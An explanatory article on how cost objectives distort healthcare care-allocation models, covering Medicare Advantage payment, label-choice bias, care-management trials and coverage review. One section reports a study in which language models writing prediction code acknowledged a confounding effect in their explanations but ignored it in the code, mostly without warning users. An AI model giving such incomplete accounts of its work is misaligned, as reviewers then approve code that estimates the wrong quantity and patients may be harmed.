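# Cost-minimizing objectives in care-allocation AI: how they cause hidden harm and how to catch it before deployment

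## What care-allocation models do and where cost enters them

A care-allocation model is software that estimates something about a patient, such as next year's medical spending or the length of a nursing-facility stay, to help an insurer, hospital or public programme decide how much care to offer or pay for. Developers fit the model to past records, mostly insurance claims, diagnoses and assessments of how well people walk, wash and dress, then run it on patients whose outcomes aren't yet known. The technique can be simple. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, defines an algorithm as any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, from a simple bedside score to software that reads X-rays.

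Some of these models help decide who is offered extra care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, in which nurses give additional attention to people with complex conditions. Places are scarce, so the health system ranks its patients by a risk score. In the typical arrangement that Obermeyer and colleagues describe, staff fast-track patients with the top few percent of scores into the programme and screen out those with the lowest. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that predicted patients' costs, although its users wanted to know about their needs.

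Other models help limit care. They are used in utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether a policy covers the care and whether the patient medically needs it. This review is called prior authorization when the insurer will pay only if the provider gets approval before giving the care, and continued-stay review when the patient is already in a facility. A model can sort incoming requests or forecast how long a stay should last, as nH Predict does for nursing facilities.

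When an insurer wrongly cuts a patient's stay short, the patient receives a notice and can appeal, but a patient whose risk score is too low never gets a call from a nurse and has no reason to suspect that a score existed.

### One patient's path through post-acute care

Much of the argument about limiting care concerns post-acute care, the recuperation and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare is the original form of the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. *Post-acute care* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that about 41 percent of hospital discharges in traditional Medicare led to such care in 2023. The table combines payment and length-of-stay figures from *Post-acute care* with provider counts from MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026).

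| Setting | What it provides | Providers, 2024 | Average traditional Medicare payment, 2024 | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | Daily skilled nursing or therapy | 14,518 | $20,970 per stay | 30.7 days |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Intensive therapy, typically three hours a day, under a rehabilitation physician | 1,169 | $25,300 per stay | 12.4 days |
| Home health agency | Part-time nursing or therapy for people who can hardly leave home | 12,234 | $1,937 per 30 days | 49.3 days (2023) |
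| Long-term care hospital | Prolonged hospital care for complex illness | 329 | – | – |

These settings overlap in the patients they treat. MedPAC found that where similar patients go depends on local supply, whether anyone can help at home, and even how close a rehabilitation facility is to its required quota of certain diagnoses. There are few clear criteria for who needs which level of care. A model that recommends a setting or a number of days therefore produces a precise output on a question about which clinicians often disagree.

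Mrs. Ortega, an invented patient, is 81, lives alone and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits. In January the plan calculates a risk score for each member. Her score is below the cut-off for care management, so no nurse contacts her. In March she falls and breaks a hip.

Four days after surgery, a patient's doctor recommends an inpatient rehabilitation facility, and the hospital asks her plan for prior authorization. Software may then rank the request or show the reviewer where similar patients went. The plan refuses the rehabilitation facility and approves a skilled nursing facility, which also requires prior authorization. According to CSG Actuarial, an insurance trade firm, 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for skilled nursing. Hospital discharge planners told MedPAC that some patients lose so much function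 while waiting for a plan's decision that they no longer qualify for intensive rehabilitation.

When Mrs. Ortega reaches the nursing facility, a model forecasts a stay of 17 days. How the plan's staff use such a forecast is disputed. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, use the forecast to prepare for discharge and to help choose when to review the stay. It says that coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them, and that doubtful cases go to a physician, who decides from the patient's own records without relying on the forecast. The plaintiffs allege that the tool took the physicians' place.

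If the review goes against her and she returns home on day 18, her plan may require another authorization for home nursing. The risk model also scores her again, now with a fracture and a hospital stay in her record. The new score may well place her in the care-management programme she was not selected for in January.

### How Medicare pays private plans

In 2025 about 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, were enrolled in Medicare Advantage plans, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). Traditional Medicare generally pays providers for each service, item or stay. A Medicare Advantage plan instead receives a fixed monthly amount for each member and pays for the member's care out of it.

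MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) explains how Medicare sets the amount. Each plan submits a bid, its price for covering a member of average health, including administration and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark. For most plans, the law sets the benchmark between 95 and 115 percent of traditional Medicare's spending in the same county, plus a bonus for plans with high quality ratings. A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus a rebate of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, and must spend the rebate on extra benefits such as dental care or lower charges. If a plan bids above the benchmark, Medicare pays the benchmark and members pay the rest. Medicare then adjusts the payment for each member's age, earlier diagnoses and other characteristics.

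Suppose a plan bids $1,100 a month against a benchmark of $1,300 and has a 65 percent rebate. It receives $1,100 + 0.65 × $200 = $1,230 for an average member, whether that member sees no doctor all month or spends the month in a nursing facility.

MedPAC expects Medicare to pay plans an average of $16,242 per member in 2026. An average nursing-facility stay costs more than that at traditional Medicare's 2024 rates, which work out to roughly $680 a day. At that rate, a plan that pays by the day would save about $3,400 by ending a stay five days early. Plans negotiate their own prices, so the actual saving may be smaller, but the plan would still save money. According to MedPAC, plans can gain by choosing cheaper post-acute settings, shortening nursing-facility stays, and keeping patients in hospital longer so that they need no post-acute care.

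The fixed payment also gives plans a reason to prevent illness, since a plan that keeps Mrs. Ortega from falling avoids the bills that would follow. The same insurer therefore has a financial reason to use both kinds of model. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) lists other checks on underspending: legal protections for members, rewards for high quality ratings, and dissatisfied members' freedom to switch plans. It estimates that plans spend 15 to 18 percent less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. That estimate does not measure how much of the missing care would have helped anyone.

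Taxpayers get only part of the savings, because under the rebate formula Medicare keeps 30 to 50 cents of each dollar by which a plan lowers its bid below the benchmark. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend 14 percent (about $76 billion) more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. The main reasons are that plans attract members who cost less than their risk scores predict, and that plans record more diagnoses, which raises the scores.

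### Why anyone should want to control cost

Controlling costs is still legitimate. Medicare spent $1.1 trillion in 2024, or 3.8 percent of US GDP, and MedPAC reports projections that this share will exceed 5 percent by 2032. Taxpayers have to pay for this, as do members through their premiums.

Paying for each service also distorts care decisions. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, and MedPAC warns that they may extend stays for that reason, and that rehabilitation facilities may admit people who would do as well somewhere cheaper. These providers' profit margins on traditional Medicare patients have exceeded 10 percent for most of two decades, which strengthens MedPAC's case. A longer stay can also harm patients, if only by keeping them away from home.

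The best evidence that less care can be good enough comes from Medicare's bundled-payment trials, which made hospitals and other providers responsible for the total cost of an episode such as a joint replacement. Participating providers used fewer nursing-facility stays and shortened the rest. MedPAC reports that quality generally held steady or improved on measures such as readmission, death and physical function, although two of the three models were less successful at maintaining patients' own experience of care. One study attributed over a quarter of the joint-replacement savings to patient selection. A shorter stay is therefore not in itself evidence of harm, at least where someone is measuring patients' later outcomes.

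Utilization review blocks some care that patients are entitled to, along with care they don't need. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined a sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Of the denied prior-authorization requests, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is now old, and it is a share of denials rather than of all requests, the vast majority of which insurers approve.

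### Ideal target, label, proxy and threshold

Four terms let us say exactly where a model goes wrong. A hospital might have nurses who can visit some of its patients with heart failure, and want to choose the patients whose health the visits would protect most. That protection is the ideal target, the outcome the decision is meant to serve.

No database holds that quantity, because the hospital would have to observe the same patient's year both with and without the visits. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes more generally that decision-makers often care about what would happen under a different course of action, whereas data sets record only what did happen. The developer therefore trains the model to predict next year's spending, which the hospital does record. Spending is the label, the recorded quantity that the model predicts, and also a proxy, because it stands in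 for the ideal target. The hospital then sets a threshold of $30,000 and enrols everyone whose predicted spending is above it.

Suppose two patients have equally weak hearts. One lives near the hospital, keeps every appointment and will cost $34,000. The other has no car, misses appointments and will cost $12,000. Even if the model predicts both costs exactly, the hospital sends a nurse to the first patient and not to the second, who may need the nurse more. This is label-choice bias, in which the label differs from the ideal target more for some patients than for others. Obermeyer and colleagues report that in their work with health organisations, this problem was far more common than models that predicted the right target inaccurately.

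### Four places where a cost objective enters

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between what people build, tune or pay for a system to do and what it is supposed to do. In care allocation, a cost objective can create this mismatch through the label, the threshold, the targets that managers set for staff, or the vendor's contract.

A label in dollars is easy to recognise once someone asks what the model predicts, though its users may not know. In an example from Obermeyer and colleagues, the team using a "risk engine" can say only that it predicts risk, while the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost. Labels in other units can also reflect cost. The number of days that past patients spent in nursing facilities depends partly on who was paying, even though it looks like a clinical fact. Traditional Medicare pays facilities by the day and charges the patient nothing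 until day 21, when a daily charge begins ($217 in 2026). Medicare Advantage plans have reason to end stays sooner. A model trained on those stays will reproduce the effects of the payment rules as well as the pace of recovery.

An insurer can change which requests are approved without changing the model, by moving the approval threshold. Suppose a model scores each request from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to meet coverage rules, and the insurer approves everything above 40 without further checks. If the insurer raises the threshold to 60 because it needs to save money that year, more patients will have their requests reviewed, and probably more will be refused.

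Staff targets affect how people use a prediction. A coordinator who is free to disagree with a 17-day forecast uses it as information. If her manager grades her on how closely her patients' stays match the forecast, it becomes more like a limit, even though the software and written policy haven't changed.

The vendor's contract matters because many organisations buy their models, or the whole review service, from another company. A vendor paid a flat fee per case gains nothing directly from a refusal, but one paid a share of the spending it averts, as under Medicare's WISeR pilot, has a financial interest in where the threshold is set and how its reviewers treat borderline cases.

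Developers usually show that a model works by checking its predictive accuracy. They set aside some past records and compare the model's predictions with the recorded values. Of the four entry points, this check involves only the label, which developers take as given. The check can show that the model predicts spending well, but not that spending was the right thing to predict, because the comparison doesn't include the ideal target. Some accuracy measures, such as the share of high-cost patients whom a model flags, also depend on a threshold, but they still use the label to define success. The test data don't include the manager's targets or the vendor's fee.

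Accuracy figures that an organisation collects after deploying a model can mislead further. If reviewers end stays on the forecast day because their managers reward it, the recorded stays will move closer to the forecasts. The model will then appear to have become more accurate, even though only the length of patients' stays has changed.

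## Stating the decision and the outcome the model should serve

A developer can't choose a good label until someone has written down what the model is for. Projects often begin with a request such as "find our high-risk members", but one person may mean the sickest members, another those most likely to be hospitalised, and another the most expensive. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that organisations answer written questions about the prediction task and the data while still deciding whether to build a model. For care allocation, the answers should name the decision, the people it covers, the scarce resource, the ideal target, and the harms that savings can't justify.

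### Writing the specification

The decision should be an action that a particular person takes at a particular time, such as "Each month the nurse manager offers the open places". "Identify high-risk members" is inadequate because it doesn't specify what anyone will do for those members. The specification should also include what happens to patients who aren't chosen, because the programme's effect is the difference between what happens to a patient who is offered a place and what would have happened without the offer.

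The statement then lists the people the model will score and identifies those with sparse records. Someone who joined the plan last month has no claims history, and a model may treat the missing history as a sign of good health.

In care management, the scarce resource is usually nurses' time. Stating this helps keep cost out of the ranking of patients. The budget determines how many nurses the hospital employs, and so how many places it can offer, but not which patients should get them.

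The ideal target should be stated in words a patient would recognise, even if no database contains it. It should include an outcome, a time period, and a comparison with what would happen otherwise.

Harms should have fixed limits instead of prices. If a planning formula values each unplanned admission at $15,000, any change that saves $16,000 and causes one more admission counts as an improvement. A fixed limit rules out that change however large the saving. Cutting care that benefits nobody doesn't raise this conflict, although identifying such care requires separate evidence.

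Here is a specification for an invented hospital programme.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | On the first Monday of each month, the nurse manager offers open places in a six-month care-management programme. Other patients continue with usual care. |
| People covered | All adult patients of the hospital's clinics with at least one chronic condition. Nurses assess patients with under six months of records by telephone, without a score. |
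| Scarce resource | Nurse time, enough for 150 patients at once. |
| Ideal target | The improvement in a patient's health over the next 12 months that the programme would cause. |
| First measure of that target | The reduction in the chance of an unplanned hospital admission or death within 12 months. |
| Known gaps in the measure | It omits pain, daily function and strain on family. It may miss patients who can't get to a hospital. |
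| Harms not to be traded for savings | Nobody loses or waits longer for other care because of a score. Nobody uses the score in coverage decisions. A low score never blocks a referral from a doctor, nurse or patient. |
| Role of cost | Sets the number of places. Plays no part in ranking patients. |
| Evidence required | A comparison with similar patients who did not receive the programme, by random assignment if possible. |
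| Owner and review | The chief medical officer signs the specification and reviews it every year, and whenever the programme or its funding changes. |

The referral rule protects people like Mrs. Ortega, whose plan's score placed her below the cut-off even though her doctor might have known that she lived alone and was unsteady on her feet. The measure includes death because a patient who dies cannot return to hospital, so some deaths would look like successes if the hospital counted only admissions.

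### Need, risk and benefit

The ideal target is the hardest part to decide. It could be current need, the risk of a bad outcome, or the expected benefit from the programme. People often use these interchangeably, but they can produce different rankings of the same patients.

Current need is the burden of illness that a patient has now and that present care isn't meeting. A clinician can assess it, or a hospital can approximate it by counting the conditions that are out of control. Risk and benefit both concern the future. Let Y be 1 if a patient has an unplanned admission or dies within 12 months, and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the programme, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X stands for everything on record about the patient beforehand. With E for the expected value, which here is simply a probability:

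Risk = E[Y(0) | X]

Benefit = E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]

A patient's benefit depends on both their risk and how much the programme reduces it. A patient at very high risk can gain almost nothing if the programme does not reduce that risk.

The three patients in this example are invented. Mr. Adams has dialysis three times a week and already sees nurses often. Mrs. Bell has advanced heart failure that no longer responds well to treatment. Mr. Cole has diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and depression, all uncontrolled, and has hardly seen a doctor in two years. The table gives each patient's rank in brackets.

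| | Mr. Adams | Mrs. Bell | Mr. Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: conditions out of control | 1 (3rd) | 3 (2nd) | 4 (1st) |
| Risk: chance of a bad outcome without the programme | 45% (2nd) | 70% (1st) | 35% (3rd) |
| Chance of a bad outcome with the programme | 40% | 67% | 20% |
| Benefit: reduction in that chance | 5 points (2nd) | 3 points (3rd) | 15 points (1st) |
| Predicted cost next year | $95,000 (1st) | $40,000 (2nd) | $6,000 (3rd) |

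Each of the four rankings puts the patients in a different order. If the programme has two places, ranking by cost or by risk gives them to Mr. Adams and Mrs. Bell, which would prevent 8 bad outcomes for every hundred such pairs. Ranking by need selects Mr. Cole and Mrs. Bell and would prevent 18, while ranking by benefit selects Mr. Cole and Mr. Adams and would prevent 20.

If the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible with a fixed number of nurses, benefit is by definition the right target, but the measured benefit depends on which outcome the hospital counts. A nurse might do a lot for Mrs. Bell's breathlessness and for her exhausted husband in ways that don't affect her chance of admission, so a benefit of 3 points would understate what she gains. Many people also believe that the sickest patients have a claim to help even when the same hours would do more good for others. The hospital's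 leaders should make that moral judgment openly rather than leave it to whoever picks the label.

Benefit is also much harder to estimate, because an analyst has to compare similar patients who did and didn't receive the programme. Need is the easiest, since a clinician can check it at the bedside today. Risk falls in between, since a data team can estimate it from records alone if the team accounts correctly for past enrolment.

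### What trials show about targeting

Programmes for "superutilizers", people with very frequent hospital stays, rest on the hope that the patients who use the most care will also benefit from extra help. The best-known test was in Camden, New Jersey. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital data to find these patients. After discharge, it sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit them, go with them to appointments and help them apply for benefits. Eligible patients made up less than 0.5 percent of the city's population but accounted for 11 percent of its hospital spending.

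Between 2014 and 2017, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). All had at least two chronic conditions and at least one other admission in the previous six months, along with complications such as homelessness, drug use or many medicines. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3 percent of them were readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.97 to 7.61. The trial therefore rules out a reduction of more than about six percentage points, but not a smaller one that might still matter.

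The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell similarly in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have appeared very effective. Patients who qualify because of an exceptionally bad half-year tend to have a better one next even without help, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The result also depended heavily on the baseline. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the share of the same patients with an admission rose by 29 points. Any before-and-after comparison of costs will have this problem if the patients were selected for high recent cost.

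The Coalition did select high-risk patients, since more than 60 percent of the control group went back to hospital. But high risk didn't translate into a detectable benefit. We can't tell from the trial whether the Coalition chose the wrong patients or offered them too little, because it didn't compare different ways of choosing. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Coalition had planned for patients to receive a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28 percent received both. Many patients had no stable housing or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. In its own account, the Camden Coalition points to one change, a rise in the number of patients receiving food assistance. The adjusted increase was 4.6 percentage points.

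Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), a team from the Coalition and the health system Kaiser Permanente, later reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They found that patients who participated more had lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. That would be consistent with the programme helping patients who are able to take part. But participation was not assigned at random, and people who keep appointments may differ from those who don't in other ways that keep them out of hospital. The finding is therefore more a reason to run a new trial than grounds for overturning the original result.

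A study of blood-pressure treatment compares risk with benefit more directly. In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) pooled data on 10,672 participants from two trials that had randomly assigned people to a systolic target below 120 or below 140. They used a causal forest, which estimates the treatment effect for each patient by combining many decision trees that sort patients into groups with different treatment effects. An ordinary prediction model would instead estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke.

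The researchers then compared two rules for deciding whom to treat intensively. The risk rule selected everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130, and the benefit rule selected everyone whose estimated benefit was above zero. Intensive treatment reduced the three-year chance of a cardiovascular event by an average of 1.65 percentage points among people selected by the risk rule and 9.36 points among those selected by the benefit rule. That is roughly one event prevented for every 61 people treated under the risk rule and one for every 11 under the benefit rule. About a fifth of the people with pressures of 130 or more got no benefit.

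Blood pressure alone is a crude measure of risk, but *The High-benefit Approach*, a review by Inoue (2025), reports similar results with a fuller cardiovascular risk score. A larger weakness is that the averages cover only the people each rule selected, so they don't show which rule would prevent more events in total. The comparison also reuses past trial data, and this work has not yet tested the rules by having clinics follow one or the other. The review says that the approach needs validation.

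The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment found that giving low-income adults Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, had no significant effect on their blood pressure on average. *Heterogeneous effects of Medicaid coverage on cardiovascular risk factors* (Inoue, Athey and colleagues, 2024) identified a group of participants whose blood pressure did improve. According to Inoue, people in this group had spent little or nothing on health care beforehand. A model that ranked people by past or predicted spending would have put them last.

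For depression, however, older people with extensive physical or mental illness gained the most from the same coverage. So it would be a mistake to replace a rule that favours high-cost patients with one that favours low-cost patients. Who benefits depends on the programme and the outcome, and an organisation has to estimate this for its own case.

### The argument against allocating by prediction

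Some critics doubt that a better target is enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones. The eight included a tool for predicting reoffending, a child-maltreatment score, and Optum's medical risk score, ImpactPro.

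Wang and colleagues tested the eight systems against seven objections. Two are relevant to this section: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the recorded target may differ from what people care about. The others are that training data rarely match the place of use, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that people can't effectively contest the results, and that people adapt their behaviour to the score. The team found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations and concluded that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. Some of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or the team's own reasoning. For ImpactPro, though, they rate the evidence of a mismatched target as concrete.

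Their most useful example for health care is a dispute over joint replacement. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. They suggested that hip and knee replacements were similar because a patient who will die within a year doesn't live long enough to enjoy the new joint, so a model of mortality could help redirect operations. By their own calculation, replacing the riskiest 10 percent of recipients with lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

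Wang and colleagues point out that this means nearly four mistaken postponements for each futile operation averted. They also object that survival is a poor measure of how much pain a new joint would relieve or how a patient weighs the risk. Their count of mistakes is a little one-sided because it leaves out the patients who would receive the operations that the 38,533 lost. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which group would gain more from surgery. The mortality model doesn't estimate that, so the umbrella comparison doesn't hold. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if a model flags only the riskiest 1 percent.

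But removing the model does not remove the hidden target. Wang and colleagues raise this reply themselves, drawing on work by Johnson and Zhang. Officials who write eligibility rules often start from a vague agreement to help the "deserving", choose criteria that seem relevant, and never test whether the rules achieve anything. Organised groups get their favourite categories added. Individual judgment can be even vaguer. A nurse manager who picks patients she thinks will "do well with us" may, without knowing it, be favouring those who answer the phone and are pleasant to deal with. An auditor can look up a model's label and recalculate every score, but can't rerun the manager's choices on last year's patients.

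The reply is persuasive against anyone who would hand the decision back to unexamined judgment, but the developer still has to justify the model, because rules and human choices can be tested too. Wang and colleagues note that well-designed formulas simple enough to calculate by hand match machine learning across a range of tasks. They also defend broad categories that the public can debate. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US states gave health workers early access partly to recognize the danger they had faced, a reason that a ranking by predicted mortality would leave out.

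The justification a model needs should depend on what is at stake. Wang and colleagues require more justification when consequences are severe, when people have little choice, and when a system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. By that standard, a model that helps an insurer end a nursing-facility stay needs more justification than one that prompts a nurse to make a phone call.

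One of their alternatives, the partial lottery, suits care management particularly well. If 400 patients meet a clear standard of need and the programme has 150 places, the hospital can draw names. In doing so, it acknowledges how little anyone knows about who will benefit. The draw also creates a randomly chosen comparison group, which Camden needed a formal trial to obtain. After a year or two, the hospital can use data from its own patients to estimate the programme's benefit. Staff would have to exempt patients who plainly can't wait.

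### When a language model writes the prediction code

Data teams increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and when a request leaves the target vague, the language model chooses it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how language models handle such requests. They studied only one error, training on outcomes that earlier decisions had already changed, which they call decision dependency.

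Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Fifty joined a care-management programme last year, and 10 of them had a bad outcome. Of the fifty who didn't join, 20 had a bad outcome. A model trained on all 100 predicts a risk of 30 percent for the next such patient, whose risk without the programme is 40 percent. If the hospital enrols patients above 35 percent, it will turn this patient away, even though the programme halves the risk. The more the programme helps patients like this one, the lower their predicted risk. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which a model learned that people with asthma had a lower risk of readmission, because hospitals had been more likely to put them in intensive care and the better care had lowered their risk.

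Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction problem, a data dictionary and ten sample rows, and asked for code. The problems came from child welfare, health care and employment, and the seven versions of the prompt ranged from no guidance to a complete specification. Each model received 30 requests per prompt version for each of four data sets, which gave 9,240 responses in all. The results below are for the health-care setting, where correct code had to estimate what a patient's care would cost if the patient were not enrolled in care management.

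| What the prompt provided | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models, available in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General setting and data only | 0% correct | 2% correct |
| Also how the programme affects outcomes and how staff will use predictions | 57% | 99% |
| Formal target, assumption and training procedure | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, even the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, almost always estimated the wrong quantity. In 40 percent of the newer models' unguided health-care responses, the explanation acknowledged that enrolment affects outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Fewer than half of those responses warned the user. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could easily approve a model that estimates the wrong quantity.

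Another language model graded the responses, and the researchers did not run the code. One researcher checked samples by hand and agreed with the grader about whether the code was correct in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. The patient records were synthetic, so real hospital requests might produce somewhat different rates.

Even a perfect score doesn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the prompts named cost as the outcome. Zhang and Coston say that correcting for past enrolment doesn't make cost a good measure of need, so a model could follow the full specification and still rank Mr. Cole last. People may not catch such a choice either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly told an AI agent which outcome measure to favour, and 92 percent of expert analysts went along with the choice.

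A prompt sets the target by stating it in words and notation, identifying the outcome and decision columns, explaining how past decisions affected outcomes, and specifying which records to train on and why. For the invented hospital programme, it might read:

> Estimate each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital admission or death in the 12 months from 1 January if the patient does not join the care-management programme. The outcome Y is the column "bad_outcome_12m". Do not use spending as the outcome. The column "enrolled" (T) shows who joined; joining may have lowered the chance of a bad outcome. Use only information from before 1 January as predictors (X). Train on patients who did not join, so that the model estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. Assume that, without the programme, patients who joined would have had the same chance of a bad outcome as patients with the same X who did not join,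 and that every kind of patient includes some who did not join. State these assumptions in the answer.

The last sentence is worth including because language models seldom state the assumptions unprompted. When Zhang and Coston told them to train a model on patients outside the programme but didn't supply the assumptions, only 11 percent of the newer language models' health-care responses named one. The assumptions can easily be false. If nurses enrolled people who looked frail in ways that nobody recorded, the patients left out were healthier than their records suggest, and the trained model will underestimate risk for frail patients.

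This prompt sets risk as the target. To estimate benefit, the analyst must also estimate E[Y | X, T = 1], the expected outcome among patients who joined, and subtract it from the risk. This is difficult with ordinary records. In the study's health-care data, only about 0.9 percent of patient records showed enrolment, far too few to judge how the programme affects many different kinds of patient. Whichever target the prompt sets, Zhang and Coston advise the analyst to check which columns the code uses for the outcome, the decision and the predictors, which records it trains on, and how it weights them.

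## Telling wasteful care from needed care

Like a hospital choosing patients for care management, an insurer that wants a model to find wasteful care needs to estimate how much difference the care would make to a particular patient. For the insurer, that difference is the patient's chance of a bad outcome if it refuses to pay for the care, minus the chance if it pays.

Suppose Mrs. Ortega's nursing facility asks her plan to cover one more week. If she goes home alone on day 18, her risk of returning to hospital or dying within 90 days is 22 percent. If she stays the week, it is 18 percent, so a refusal raises her risk by 4 percentage points. If the plan refuses but sends a nurse to her home every day, her risk might be 19 percent, only 1 point higher than if she stayed. The value of the week depends on what would replace it, which the request doesn't show.

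Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023) write in *Long-Term Care Hospitals* that waste has no universal definition, but that commentators usually mean spending that does not improve patients' health. That includes both useless treatment and overpayment for treatment that works. Data teams can easily confuse either with care that breaks a coverage rule, or that costs more or lasts longer than usual. The examples below are invented and assume that a nursing facility costs $680 a day, or $4,760 a week.

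| Kind of care | What defines it | An extra week in a nursing facility |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | The patient would do as well or better without it | The patient walks safely, has help at home and wants to leave |
| Benefit small for its price | The patient would lose something, but the money would do more good elsewhere | The week prevents one readmission for every 500 patients, at about $2.4 million each |
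| Fails a coverage rule | The request doesn't meet the payer's written criteria, whatever the care would do | The patient no longer needs daily skilled care but can't yet manage her stairs |
| Expensive or long | The bill or the stay exceeds some comparison figure | The patient has an infected wound and is on day 31, when most people leave by day 20 |

A claims file can show whether care was expensive, and often whether it met a rule. It can't by itself show whether care had no benefit, or too little for its price, because both depend on what would have happened without the care. Deciding that a benefit was too small also requires judging what else the money would buy. A plan that may keep part of the saving has a financial interest in finding the benefit too small.

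### Why past denials and long stays make poor labels

"Previously denied" is a convenient label for waste because every insurer has years of decisions on file, but it includes reviewers' mistakes. A model trained on it would learn to treat as waste some requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, like those wrongly denied in the inspector general's sample. The label also leaves out useless care that reviewers approved. Even a correct denial shows only that the request failed a rule. Many patients then go without the care, so the insurer never observes how they would have done with it. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can record.

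If "longer than similar patients" means longer than the median, about half of all stays will qualify, even if every patient leaves on the right day. Patients with identical records stay for different lengths of time partly because of things the records omit, such as confusion at night or a daughter who can't come until the weekend, and some of these are good reasons to stay.

Payment rules also distort the comparison. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) found that, in 5.6 million traditional Medicare admissions, patients left on day 20, the last day before the daily charge begins, more often than on any other day. A patient who stays until day 24 may therefore look slow compared with people who left because they couldn't afford to stay.

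Comparing all patients with a single overall average is even worse. *The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023) found that patients with the longest predicted stays gained the most from an additional day. A model that treats long stays as waste would flag many of these patients.

### Long-term care hospitals

The strongest evidence that a whole category of care is wasteful concerns long-term care hospitals, which must keep their patients for an average of at least 25 days. Einav and colleagues studied what happened when the first such hospital opened in a local market, as it did in 186 markets between 1998 and 2014. They couldn't compare the hospitals' patients directly with those in nursing facilities, because the hospitals' patients are much sicker. An opening suddenly changes where patients go, while the patients stay much the same. If the market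 would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, a jump in outcomes at that moment is probably due to the new hospital.

Among the patients most likely to go to a long-term care hospital, the opening of one raised the share who went by 9.2 percentage points and raised Medicare spending by an average of $1,894 per patient in the group. If the extra spending comes only from the patients whose destination changed, it amounts to about $20,600 for each of them ($1,894 ÷ 0.092). The full-sample estimate, which is more precise, is $29,583.

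Einav and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this money. Patients owed $2,420 more out of pocket and were no more likely to get home within 90 days. Deaths within 90 days rose by an estimated 10.1 percentage points, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a reduction of more than 2.6 points. About four-fifths of the patients would otherwise have gone to a skilled nursing facility, at about $450 a day instead of $1,400. The economists calculate that Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year.

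The study may still have missed some benefit. It had no data on pain, daily function or comfort, although improvements in these would have to be worth about $1,100 a day to justify the cost. The data can't rule out a 2.5 percentage point reduction in deaths, which would mean 25 lives saved per thousand patients. The estimates also exclude the roughly one-fifth of patients who would have gone to a long-term care hospital even before one opened locally, and these patients may have had the strongest reasons to go.

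The same study shows how poorly a coverage rule can track benefit. Since 2016, Medicare has paid the full long-term care hospital rate only for patients who meet clinical criteria, such as three days in intensive care or a long period on a ventilator. Einav and colleagues found no sign that patients who would qualify benefited more than the rest. The estimates for deaths were, if anything, worse for those patients, though the difference could be due to chance. There would be no evidence that a model trained to flag patients who fail this rule was finding the ones who could safely go elsewhere.

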